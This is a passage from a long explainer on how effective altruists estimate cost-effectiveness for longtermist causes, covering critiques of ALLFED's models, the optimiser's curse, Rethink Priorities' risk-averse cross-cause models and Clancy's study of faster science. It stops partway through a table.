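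A companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, applied the same approach to disasters that shut down electricity and industry. Their confidence that this work is more cost-effective than AI safety was lower, at 50% to 88% for spending about $40 million, and they thought AI safety should receive more money overall.

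### How far an outsider lowered the estimate

Denkenberger had posted an earlier version of the food model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, in 2018. It gave about 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good spent on food than on AI safety, and about 60% confidence for the 100 millionth dollar. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) replaced some of the inputs with his own, which lowered the 95% to about 50% and the 60% to 15%. Sempere endorsed the 50% figure but thought 15% was probably too low.

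Part of the fall came from a misunderstanding. Denkenberger's model assumed that preparation would prevent 3% to 50% of the damage that a nuclear war does to humanity's future. Sempere had read this as 3% to 50% of the whole future, which seemed far too high, so he used 0% to 5% instead. After Denkenberger explained the figure in the comments, Sempere raised the range in his own model to 0% to 15% but did not change the published percentages.

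Sempere and ALLFED also had different projects in mind. Sempere had assumed a cost between $50 million and $50 billion, which would pay for some working factories and supply chains. ALLFED proposed to spend $30 million to $200 million on plans and research, and expected countries to convert paper mills and other existing plants after the disaster. Sempere answered that such a plan might achieve between a half and a tenth as much as the one he had modelled, because institutions ignore or forget plans.

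He argued by comparison that someone with $100 million in 1980 who knew a pandemic or a financial crisis was coming, but not what kind, could probably not have reduced the harm from COVID-19 or the 2008 crash by more than 10%. Denkenberger replied that governments had already spent billions preparing for pandemics, whereas he could find no preparation for feeding whole populations through several years without harvests, so the first money spent on this should achieve much more. His reply is reasonable on the value of early money, but it doesn't address the worry that nobody will remember the plan.

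Sempere's result is less damaging to ALLFED than the drop from 95% to 50% suggests, because many longtermists considered AI safety the best cause available. An even chance of beating it would make resilient foods an excellent use of money. Sempere found the case for an organisation in this area fairly solid, although he doubted the original 95% and wanted independent experts to assess ALLFED's work.

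The gap is much larger between the survey version of ALLFED's model and an estimate by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, who spent 15 to 20 hours on a possible pilot project for scaling up food production in a nuclear winter. Buhl estimated that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost about $260 million, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. In ALLFED's model, preserving 0.01% of the future's value costs between $50,000 and $50 million. The measures and projects differ, but Buhl's central figure is more than five times the top of ALLFED's range. That figure still met Buhl's standard of $500 million for the same reduction.

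### Zhang's explanation for high estimates

Zhang's 2021 post used ALLFED as one of its examples of motivated reasoning, which means looking harder for reasons to believe what one would like to be true. This can happen without dishonesty. Zhang repeated the story of a consultant whom a start-up paid in the 1990s to analyse the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device. The company never pressed for a good result, but about a decade after the work ended, the consultant reread the published analysis and found that almost every choice in it slightly favoured the device. The reviewers had not noticed because each choice was reasonable by itself.

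Small biases compound when an estimate multiplies its inputs. If ten inputs are each 10% too favourable, the result is about 2.6 times what it should be, and if they are each 20% too favourable, it is more than six times what it should be.

The people who make estimates are also self-selected. Zhang compared them with people who work at cryptocurrency start-ups, many of which make sense only if the price of bitcoin rises at least fivefold. Even if everyone's first guess about bitcoin were honest, the people who joined these companies would mostly be those who had guessed high. Similarly, people who think that food after a nuclear war is a neglected problem are the most likely to join ALLFED and write its estimates. Reading several analyses does not remove this bias if enthusiasts wrote all of them.

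Zhang thought effective altruism was especially vulnerable to motivated reasoning because its members often have strong reasons to favour an answer before they investigate, and rarely find out whether they were right. If motivated reasoning is common, reviewers should find that an organisation's mistakes mostly favour its own conclusions.

The post gave several examples. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had taken most of the credit for some people's changes of career plan, but some of those people gave it much less credit when a researcher from Open Philanthropy asked for details. Critics of Animal Charity Evaluators found errors that mostly made animal charities look better. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, paid a consultancy sympathetic to its mission to study the cost of growing meat in factories, and the findings were far more favourable than those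 of an earlier study by a more sceptical analyst.

Zhang also suspected that groups trying to influence careers and donations ignore harm, tending to assume that a carefully considered change is either good or neutral. Zhang thought nobody should be more than about 75% sure that a given change is good. If the other 25% of changes do as much harm as the good ones do good, the expected benefit is half what it would be if every change were good, because 75 minus 25 is 50.

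Zhang acknowledged that this evidence proved little. He claimed only that the examples are what one would expect if motivated reasoning were common. They are also roughly what one would expect if effective altruist organisations were unusually good and sometimes made mistakes. Zhang had not read most of the internal evaluations closely and had not taken a representative sample. The ALLFED example is weaker than it looked, since some of the fall in the estimate came from the reviewer's own error. Sempere thought that ALLFED had suffered for being unusually transparent, because critics can only lower an estimate if a group publishes one.

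A commenter offered a counterexample to the claim that organisations almost never judge their own work a failure. In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, was teaching people to reason with explicit probabilities. Its staff saw little effect and eventually dropped much of the curriculum. They relied mainly on their own impressions rather than a cost-effectiveness calculation, although a randomised trial had also given disappointing results. Another reader asked whether the curriculum had been the problem and whether the new one worked better. The case shows at least that an organisation can conclude that its own work is failing without recording that conclusion in a published estimate.

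A year later, Zhang wrote a harsh review of the post, saying that it treated effective altruists as a single group, although a small number of people make most of the important decisions, and that it criticised very few of those decisions. It also focused on what people did, when failing to act might be the bigger problem. Zhang knew of no important decision that had improved because of the post and concluded that it had probably not been worth the time it took to write or read. One reader disagreed, pointing out that 11 other forum posts had cited it and that it might have changed many people's thinking slightly. Zhang replied that citations could be good or bad, depending on whether they led to better decisions. Zhang did not withdraw the charge of bias, but the review is an example of an effective altruist evaluating their own work and judging it negatively.

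### The optimiser's curse

The bias that comes merely from picking the projects with the highest estimates can be large. Suppose a funder considers 20 projects, each of which is really worth 10 units. The analysts are unbiased, but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0 and 20. The highest of 20 such errors is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking project will therefore appear to be worth

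*10 + 1.87 × 10 ≈ 29*

The funder picks the project with the highest estimate and gets a value of 10. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimiser's curse. It grows with the number of projects and the size of the errors. With 100 projects, the winner would appear to be worth about 35. With 20 projects and errors twice as large, it would appear to be worth about 47.

Zhang left this complication out of the post but raised it in the comments, using the example of an organisation that picks the best two of 20 interventions. With the same numbers, those two would appear to be worth about 26 each, and the 18 rejected ones about 8 each. If the organisation published only those two estimates, reviewers would find them far too high and might accuse it of wishful thinking, even though all 20 estimates together were right on average.

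The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, and to move it further if it is less reliable. GiveWell made this argument in 2011. When both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the formula is

*adjusted estimate = m + [s² ÷ (s² + e²)] × (x − m)*

Here *x* is the estimate, *e* is the standard deviation of its error, *m* is the average true value of projects of that kind, and *s* is the standard deviation of those true values. In the example, every project is worth 10, so *s* is zero and the formula reduces the estimate of 29 to 10. If the true values had a standard deviation of 5, the fraction in brackets would be 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2, and the estimate would become 13.8. If they had a standard deviation of 10, it would become 19.5.

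Very large estimates are usually also the least reliable, so past a certain point the formula can give a lower result for a higher estimate. Suppose that *m* is 0, *s* is 1 and the error is always as large as the estimate. An estimate of 1 then becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. *Expected value estimates you can take somewhat literally*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that this problem is especially acute for effective altruists because they seek out the causes with the highest estimates. It also says that it is hard to work out how far to adjust an estimate, which is partly why groups like GiveWell have warned against relying on explicit estimates.

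Longtermists can object that a bell curve makes enormous values practically impossible from the start. If projects differ by factors of thousands or millions, it makes more sense to adjust the logarithm of the estimate. Moving an estimate halfway back on a logarithmic scale turns a millionfold advantage over the typical project into a thousandfold one, which is still huge. So the size of the correction depends on how widely projects differ in the good they do, and for longtermist projects nobody has a record of results that would show this.

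If *m* is zero, the adjustment leaves every positive estimate positive, just as a flat cut does. It can turn a positive estimate negative only if the funder expects projects of that kind to do harm on average. For instance, with an *m* of −5 and a fraction of one half, an estimate of 3 becomes −1. People disagree about whether −5 is a fair starting point for AI projects.

### Telling the two explanations apart

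The optimiser's curse and motivated reasoning would both cause the published estimates for chosen projects to fall on review, so a fall doesn't favour either explanation. Estimates for rejected projects would be more informative, because the curse would make them slightly too low on average, while wishful thinking about the whole field would make them too high as well. A reviewer could also compare the size of the drop with what the curse alone would produce. In the example with 20 projects, the curse accounts for an average drop of 19 units, so if the winners in many such rounds fell by 40 on average, something else would have to explain the rest.

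A reader of Zhang's post suggested watching how organisations reassess their own work. An honest group that has merely been unlucky should move towards the truth, even if slowly, while a group that reasons from its wishes should drift towards the answer it wants. ALLFED's record on this test is mixed. After Sempere's critique, its confidence in the survey version rose from about 95% to 98% for the next dollar and from about 60% to 84% for the 100 millionth. But the revised model also lowered the chance of nuclear war because the warning systems had not caused one in 47 years, which counted against resilient foods.

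Reviewers would also have to choose estimates at random. Critics naturally pick the ones that look too good, and those will tend to fall on review even if estimates in general are fair. In the discussion *Cost effectiveness of longtermist interventions*, for example, one contributor considered an estimate that lobbying to limit nuclear arsenals was 5,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and guessed that the real figure was more like 10 times. If the guess is right, that estimate was far too high, but it is very weak evidence of how often longtermist estimates are too high.

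The kind of independent review Zhang wanted has happened in a few cases. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had outsiders assess the resilient foods paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Taylor, 2023) summarises the evaluations, and ALLFED's researchers published a response. Reviewers also make mistakes. Sempere reported two significant errors in his earlier evaluation of 24 grants, and significant errors in at least three of ten assessments of forum posts.

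### Estimates that stay private

These tests all require a full set of estimates, including those for rejected projects. Funders rarely publish such a set, even when they make many estimates internally, as Open Philanthropy does. Three grantmakers told Zhang that such calculations played only a small part in their decisions.

There are defensible reasons not to publish estimates. Contributors to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects*, a forum discussion, argued that rigorous evaluations would take a lot of experts' time and still leave enormous uncertainty, and that visible progress on a project is often a poor predictor of its success. One of them thought that quick estimates mainly help grantmakers clarify their own intuitions. Readers of Zhang's post added that some analyses may contain sensitive information. But these reasons support publishing a rough number with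 a warning, or publishing a sample, as much as they support publishing nothing. Zhang argued that giving up numbers doesn't remove bias and makes it harder for others to find.

Sempere's review shows how hard it is to evaluate longtermist organisations numerically. He set out to test whether this could work and finished without figures that would let a donor rank them. He considered harm mostly in words. For example, he worried that a British parliamentary group for future generations, which spent about $40,000 in 2020, might put politicians off longtermist ideas by presenting them too early, or stop someone more capable from starting a better group. He judged that an early foothold in Parliament was worth these risks. A reader can dispute his judgement that the project was good on balance, but he gave no calculation to check.

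*GiveWell for AI safety* (2025) describes a similar attempt by the writer Lydia Nottingham to evaluate donations to AI safety charities. There were more than 50 organisations, too many for Nottingham to assess. The post praises the transparency of GiveWell's early years, mentions that some people wanted the same from Open Philanthropy, and asks whether Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, could publish evaluations instead.

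### Why political work once had to show its numbers

In July 2023, Thorstad asked on his blog why effective altruists had changed their standards. Some had once dismissed political action because nobody had produced a detailed cost-effectiveness analysis of it, but they now promoted longtermist projects with little or no such analysis. If they had discovered new arguments against cost-effectiveness analysis, he wanted to know what these were and when they had become influential. Otherwise, critics could suspect that the change had social rather than philosophical causes.

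smountjoy, in *The value of cost effectiveness analysis*, brought the question to the Effective Altruism Forum and admitted to being one of those who had switched. smountjoy's own explanation was that the arguments had come to seem stronger on a second look, but smountjoy agreed that the whole episode smelled of motivated reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had reportedly given a more practical account. He had begun with projects that were easy to measure because that was feasible at the time, and had widened his focus as he learned more, without ever holding that good work must come with a calculation. That would clear Karnofsky of inconsistency, but not the people who had used the lack of a calculation as an argument against politics.

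Another reply defended the double standard of demanding more evidence from political work than from most longtermist work, on the grounds that political work can do harm. On this view, a pandemic plan based on a mistaken estimate might still do some good, for instance by wiping out ordinary flu, so the mistake matters little. But a political campaign that goes wrong can leave the world worse off, and people in politics are under constant pressure to reason badly.

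A third reader objected that AI safety work can backfire too. It can speed up the development of dangerous systems, directly or by encouraging others, and work on biological risks can spread dangerous information. The defence is weakest for AI policy, which is both longtermist and political. If the risk of harm justified asking political campaigners for a calculation, it also justifies asking people who want to regulate AI for one, and their calculation would need a term for harm.

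## Rethink Priorities' model, which allows projects to backfire

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the years of healthy life they gain per $1,000. Unlike the standard calculation, the model includes a term for harm. Users can change the inputs, including the chance that a project backfires and makes extinction more likely.

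### How the model works

Like ALLFED's model of resilient foods, this one takes a range for each input and calculates results from random draws, in this case 150,000. Users set the ranges and specify which values within them are more likely. The average of the results estimates the project's expected value, and their spread shows how much a single outcome might differ from it.

In every draw, the software also randomly generates the outcomes of events outside the project. If an analyst gives a campaign a 30% chance of failure, about 70% of the draws would show the full benefit, and the rest would show nothing, or a loss if failure does damage. The analyst could instead cut the campaign's estimated benefit by 30%. If failure only wastes money, that gives the same average, but it doesn't show how often donors would get nothing in return.

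Rethink Priorities assumed that an existential risk project changes the risk only for a few decades. In most draws the project makes no difference, because humanity would have survived anyway or dies out in spite of it. In a few, the project prevents an extinction, and the years of life that follow count in its favor. In a few others, it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, and the lost years count against it. By default, the model counts only the first 1,000 years and limits the population to Earth's capacity. Users can extend this period, in which case the model assumes that humanity spreads through space at a constant speed in all directions, as in one version of Tarsney's model.

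### The settings for a large AI project

The model came with placeholder values for several imaginary projects, one of them an AI safety project costing more than $8 billion. It has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk of extinction and a 30% chance that it raises it, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. If the full benefit counts as 1, the expected effect is

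*0.027 × (0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.027 × 0.61 ≈ 0.016*

or about 1.6% of the full benefit. Without the harm term it would be 1.9%, so allowing for backfire lowers the estimate by only about an eighth.

The 30% figure for harm probably means that a backfire raises extinction risk by 30% of the amount that success would have reduced it. Laura Duffy, who helped build the model, defined the corresponding input this way in a related study from the same Rethink Priorities series. If the figure instead meant a 30% increase in the total risk of extinction, the project would be harmful in expectation unless success removed at least 13% of the total risk (0.30 × 0.30 ÷ 0.70). Rethink Priorities thought it implausible that any single project would remove a significant portion of the risk from any threat.

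On that reading, the sign depends on two numbers. Let *b* be the chance of harm if the project has any effect, and *h* the size of the harm as a fraction of the benefit. The expected value is positive as long as

*b < 1 ÷ (1 + h)*

With an *h* of 0.3, the project's expected value stays positive until the chance of harm, if the project has any effect, passes about 77%. If harm and benefit are equal in size, the limit is 50%. The 97.3% chance of no effect brings the expected value closer to zero but can't change its sign.

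This project would look good even at Muehlhauser's nearly even odds. With a 49% chance of harm, the part of the formula in brackets falls from 0.61 to 0.36, still well above zero. A policy that speeds up an arms race could do as much damage as a good policy prevents, though harm may be smaller than the benefit, since a project designed to reduce risk would presumably raise it only by accident. Users have to decide how the two compare before they run the model, because they supply both *b* and *h*.

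Rethink Priorities told users to put "very little trust" in the model's placeholder values. The team had hoped to base them on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on them. One reader noticed that preventing natural disasters was about as cost-effective as AI safety in the model, although many longtermists think natural extinction risk is tiny. A developer explained that, over 1,000 years, much of the value comes from preventing disasters much less severe than extinction. Another reader worried that people would use the placeholder values anyway.

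A third objected that $8 billion should buy much more than a 3% chance of success. The developer replied that AI safety might be too hard to solve with money, or easy enough not to need it, and that even a good technical solution would face daunting political obstacles. But the developer conceded that billions of dollars would probably change things, so perhaps the chance of having some effect should be higher and the chance of that effect being good should be lower.

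That concession could raise both the project's expected value and its risk of doing harm. Suppose the chance of an effect doubles to 5.4%, and the chance that the effect is harmful rises from 30% to 45%. The expected effect grows from 1.6% to 2.2% of the full benefit, so a donor who looks only at expected value would prefer the new version, even though the overall chance of making things worse triples from 0.8% to 2.4%.

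The model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes, but not outcomes as bad as extinction in which people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. If an AI policy prevented extinction by giving a government or company permanent dictatorial power, the model would count only the benefit.

### What the simulations showed

With inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, existential risk projects had much higher expected value over the long term than anything else in the model. It found that the most important inputs were how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Allowing even a very small chance of fast settlement makes the expected value enormous.

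One critic thought the model still undervalued the future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. A developer answered that the exact figure hardly matters to the model's main purpose, because any very large future makes work to prevent extinction look extremely valuable. In the developer's view, the risk that the work fails or backfires stays the same however many people might live.

When users allowed a long future, the average of 150,000 draws swung between positive and negative from one run to the next. A hypothetical case helps explain why. Suppose the large AI project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points when it works and raises it by 0.03 points when it backfires. In 150,000 draws, it would work about 2,800 times and backfire about 1,200 times. But it would prevent an extinction in only about three draws, and there would be roughly a 30% chance that it caused an extinction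 in at least one. If it causes an extinction in a draw where humanity would have settled the galaxy, and the three it prevents are in draws where humanity would soon have died out anyway, the run's average is negative.

These swings come from using too few draws, not from uncertainty about the sign. Rethink Priorities found that they even out after billions of draws. For a given set of inputs, the short formula above gives the sign without any simulation. The inputs may still be wrong, and running more draws can't resolve that.

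Ordinary projects could also get a large share of their expected value from rare combinations of inputs, some too extreme to fit on the team's charts. The result then depends heavily on where the user sets the limits of each range, and people have the least evidence about those limits. Rethink Priorities warned that entering a range can make users wrongly feel they have accounted for their ignorance when the range itself is somewhat arbitrary. Some philosophers prefer to keep a range of expected values in such cases instead of averaging it into one number.

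The model also draws every input independently of the others. Rethink Priorities pointed out that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value might be hugely negative. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fast-spreading future worth a million units, and otherwise the future is worth one unit. If a project that has an effect is 30% likely to do harm in either future, its expected value is about 6,100 units. If the chance of harm is instead 90% in the fast-spreading future and slightly below 30% in the other, the overall chance is still 30%, but the expected value is about −1,700 units.

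Whether a project's expected value is positive or negative therefore depends on the chance of backfire in the futures that hold most of the value, and the overall chance of backfire is not enough to determine it. A link between backfire and the value of the future is at least conceivable for AI, since rapid technical progress could both speed up settlement and make mistakes in safety work more damaging. Rethink Priorities did not claim that this link exists, and thought that without a specific reason to expect one, treating the inputs as independent might be the best approach.

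### When a positive expected value isn't enough

Many donors care about more than a project's average outcome. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy examined how different attitudes to risk change the ranking of projects. Someone might choose between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a gamble with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 and an estimated 1% chance of killing 1,800. The gamble saves a net 18 people in expectation, against 9.9 for the safer option. But if the true chances were 2% and 1.5%, the gamble would kill three more people than it saved in expectation.

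Duffy distinguished three kinds of risk aversion. Some donors want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction or vast animal suffering. Others dislike the risk that their own action will achieve nothing or do harm, which Duffy calls difference-making risk aversion. Donors with ambiguity aversion are wary of acting when the probabilities are very uncertain.

Making a difference to existential risk can mean preventing or causing an actual catastrophe or, more loosely, changing the probability of one. On the looser view, the donor worries about how large the change is and whether it is in the right direction. Duffy modelled this view by giving extra weight to the worst estimates of the change, which is a form of ambiguity aversion.

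The study compares two hypothetical existential risk projects. The risky one is less likely than the conservative one to have any effect, and its effect is less certain to be good, but it would achieve more if it succeeded and has a higher expected value. Duffy modeled two possible durations of impact for each project, with 90% confidence intervals of 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years. Strictly defined, the impact ends when a later event cancels the difference the project made.

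The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 3 means a gain of at least 1,000 units per $1,000, and a score of −3 means a loss of more than 1,000. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Expected value | Strict difference-making, moderate aversion | Changes in probability, lower ambiguity aversion | Changes in probability, higher ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst, moderate aversion | Avoiding the worst, with higher ambiguity aversion |
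|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, 100–1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the strict view, even a small amount of risk aversion made the risky project worse than doing nothing. The conservative project was still better than doing nothing with a small amount of risk aversion, but not with a moderate amount. Duffy illustrated the levels of risk aversion with a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000. Someone who goes by expected value takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Under one of Duffy's two strict rules, someone who would require at least a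 3% chance should fund none of the existential risk projects.

This seemingly mild preference has such a large effect because it gives rare benefits less weight and rare harms more. In a simplified version, the donor raises the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good to the power of 1.31, so a 3% chance counts as 1%. In the earlier hypothetical case, the large AI project had about a one in 53,000 chance of preventing extinction and a one in 410,000 chance of causing it. Its expected benefit is therefore almost eight times its expected harm. After the adjustment, the benefit counts as if its chance were one in 1.6 million and the harm as if its chance were one in 313,000, so the harm weighs about five times as much as the benefit.

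Whether a project helps or harms matters most on the looser view. The conservative project scores high at both levels of ambiguity aversion, while the risky one becomes worse than doing nothing at the higher level. Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes does not by itself count against existential risk work, since extinction is one of the outcomes such a donor most wants to prevent. The risky project's score becomes negative in those columns only when the donor is also strongly averse to uncertain probabilities.

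Duffy's related study shows the same pattern over a much shorter period, the next 120 to 180 years. It uses twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. Two of them differ only in the chance that an effect is harmful, which is 10% in one and 45% in the other. Their expected values are 188 and 88 years of healthy life per $1,000, both well above the 19 for malaria nets. Yet every scenario with the 45% chance became worse than doing nothing under slight strict risk aversion, while those with the 10% chance remained better than doing nothing under a small to moderate amount. All twelve scenarios have a positive expected value, but this follows from the inputs, which never include a chance of harm above 45% or a harm larger than the benefit.

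The labels for the levels are also open to question. Duffy set the "moderate" level partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than a 5% chance before they would gamble on saving 1,000 people. They were choosing between two ways of saving lives, neither of which could kill anyone, so their answers may not show how they would feel about a project that could cause a catastrophe.

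### Whether an impartial donor should avoid these risks

Impartial donors are supposed to care about what happens to people, whoever causes it. Difference-making risk aversion can lead them to choose an outcome that is worse for everyone they are trying to help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a disease is present, and it will kill ten people if it is. A treatment would save those ten, but would kill nine other people if the disease is absent. The treatment therefore replaces a 50% chance of ten deaths with a 50% chance of nine. This is better on any sensible view of the outcomes, but a donor who gives the harm they cause even 12% more weight than the good they do would refuse the treatment.

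This attitude can also make a donor inconsistent about large programmes. If a thousand projects like the one in the simplified example were combined and their chances added up, the programme would have about a 1.9% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.24% chance of causing it. The donor would approve of the programme despite rejecting each project in it. Many small donors could therefore each refuse to fund their part of a programme they all want to happen.

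The results also depend on using inaction as the baseline. When Rethink Priorities launched a new fund in 2026, readers discussed whether campaigns for farmed chickens might change land use, with enormous effects, good or bad, on wild insects. One reader argued that if donors give extra weight to the harm they might cause, most such interventions look worse than doing nothing. But doing nothing also has uncertain effects on the insects. If the campaign were the baseline instead, stopping it would look too risky for the same reason.

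Ambiguity aversion is harder to dismiss because the estimates do have a real weakness. A donor who suspects that analysts have understated the chance of backfire has good reason to hesitate, but that is a reason to raise the estimated chance and recalculate. If the donor has already done so, a further penalty for uncertainty can mean passing up help that future people would want, only because the donor is unsure how likely it is to work.

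Rethink Priorities' *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)* defends alternatives to expected value on practical grounds. It suggests that maximising expected value might be the correct standard of rationality but still a poor procedure for fallible people. A rule against risky projects could protect donors from overconfidence, but it would also stop them from funding the conservative project in Duffy's table. A donor who wants this protection therefore has more reason to demand good evidence about whether a project helps or harms than to penalise every project with a small chance of success.

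### Newer tools, from 2024 to 2026

The 2023 model could rank projects, but Rethink Priorities had not designed it to divide a budget among them. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence*, two tools released in 2024 were meant for that. The Portfolio Builder suggests how to divide donations, given a budget, an attitude to risk and some assumptions about the projects. The Moral Parliament Tool does the same for people who are unsure which moral view is right.

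In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a successor to these models to split donations among other funds. These include Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI and nuclear weapons, the pandemic funder Sentinel Bio, and a GiveWell fund. The first distribution totaled more than $700,000. An online tool called Donor Compass lets people run the same model with their own views.

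A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much expected value depends on the best few outcomes. It compares ordinary expected value with an "upside-skeptical" setting that gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces the weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th.

| Fund | Score by expected value | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
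|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The change turns all three catastrophe funds negative and barely affects GiveWell, but the AI fund differs from the other two. Sentinel Bio's loss in the right-hand column is about a twentieth of its original score, while the AI fund's is about 25 times its original score. For the AI fund, large benefits in the best 2.5% of outcomes slightly outweigh large net harm in the rest, leaving a positive expected value only about 4% as large as either. Of these models' results, this is the closest to Muehlhauser's description of AI projects.

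The AI fund's positive score may also be fragile. Rethink Priorities now runs thousands to millions of simulations per fund, while the 2023 model needed billions before its long-term results stabilized. The new model may handle the far future more efficiently, but a modest change in the inputs could easily reverse the sign of a 4% difference between two very large numbers.

Donors who are unsure how sceptical to be also have to choose whether to split their budget between views or average the views' scores. In another example, a donor gives 80% weight to the upside-skeptical view and 20% to ordinary expected value. If the donor splits a $10 million budget by those weights and spends each share according to one view, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because even a fifth of its expected-value score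 outweighs all the rest. Averaging would also give the AI fund a score of about −2 × 10³¹.

Rethink Priorities combined 14 sets of moral and factual views for its own fund. Five of these, which carry 30% of the total weight, exclude effects more than 100 years away. The estimates for the catastrophe funds mostly assume a time of perils. Duffy acknowledged that this was a weakness because risk might stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. One reader worried that the researchers' backgrounds favoured animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that he knew of no unbiased effective altruist organisation, including his own, and that Rethink Priorities published its assumptions for this reason.

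The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, lets users apply separate discounts to long-term effects for the chance that the effects fade and the chance that the estimate of whether they are good or bad is arbitrary. The second reason is close to Muehlhauser's worry, but the discount leaves the doubtful effects out, so it doesn't estimate whether they are good or bad.

In the model, every fund also becomes less cost-effective as it receives more money, but Rethink Priorities does not distinguish a falling chance of success from a rising chance of backfire. The difference could matter a great deal in AI policy, where the organisation notes that one bad intervention can damage the prospects of related ones. The fund does not yet cover meta-level work, so donors can't use the model to test Muehlhauser's preference for such work over direct AI projects.

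## Open Philanthropy's study of whether faster science is good

In November 2022 the economist Matt Clancy joined Open Philanthropy to run a grant programme for making science more productive, for example by finding better ways to choose which research to fund. Some of his colleagues worried that the programme might do harm. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy gave an example of how it could. Suppose better institutions put science a year ahead after a decade, so a cheap genetic engineering technology arrives in year nine instead of year ten. The world gets cures and inventions a year sooner, but also an extra year in which someone could use the technology to start a pandemic.

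Clancy at first thought it obvious that faster science was good. He spent about a year testing that belief in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). He focused on biology, which makes up a large part of science, and left out most risks from AI because he thought academic science was not the main driver of AI progress.

### A year of science for one family

Clancy introduced his model with the example of a parent who can delay science by one year. Their child will be born just as small groups become able to use dangerous biology. From then on, everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year in an engineered pandemic. A delay would spare the child one year of this danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so a year of science puts two lives at risk. The expected loss is *2 × d × U*, where *U* is the value of a lifetime.

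The grandchild lives with the danger either way but gains from the extra discoveries, which take decades to reach most people. If they make the grandchild's life better by a fraction *x* through income and *y* through health, the year of science is worth having when

*2 × d × U < (x + y) × U*, or *d < (x + y) ÷ 2*

Clancy estimated that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. On Open Philanthropy's scale, where a healthy year is worth 2 units, this adds 0.0025 units a year, so *x* is about 0.125%. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy attributed 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, to science, so *y* is about 0.26%. The break-even value of *d* is then roughly 0.2%. The parent should prefer the delay only if science would bring on a danger that killed more than about 16 million people a year.

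### The full model and its forecasts

The full model compares the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year. Clancy assumed that this pause would eventually cut technology-driven growth from 1% to 0.75% for one year and set back health progress by about seven months. The growth figure is partly guesswork. About a quarter of patents cite scientific papers, but nobody knows how many of those inventions needed the papers or how far inventors could get with older science.

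The timing counts against faster science because the benefits would arrive later than the dangers. Clancy allowed 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person, who would therefore start to benefit after 74 years. He assumed that the dangerous period would begin in 15 years, and a pandemic would cross borders within weeks.

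He also assumed a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, mainly through AI, that past trends are no longer a guide to the value of science. On that assumption, there is a 74% chance that no such change happens before the danger starts, but only a 22% chance that none happens before the benefits start.

Clancy estimated the danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The forecasts came from up to 89 superforecasters, who have good records in forecasting contests, and 14 biosecurity experts. Participants debated one another and could earn rewards for accurate short-term forecasts, persuasive arguments and good predictions of what other groups would say. Both groups expected engineered pandemics to become more likely after 2030, but their estimates did not converge over months of debate.

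Clancy used their answers to work out how much the new biology would add to each person's annual chance of dying. The superforecasters' figure is equivalent to an extra pandemic every 48 years that is as deadly as COVID-19 was in 2021, and the experts' figure is equivalent to one every two and a half years.

The returns below compare the good done by an average dollar spent on science with the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Clancy preferred the second version of the model, in which health gains gradually slow and the world's population levels off at around 13 billion.

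| Source of the risk estimate | Added chance of death per year | Return, simple version | Return, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
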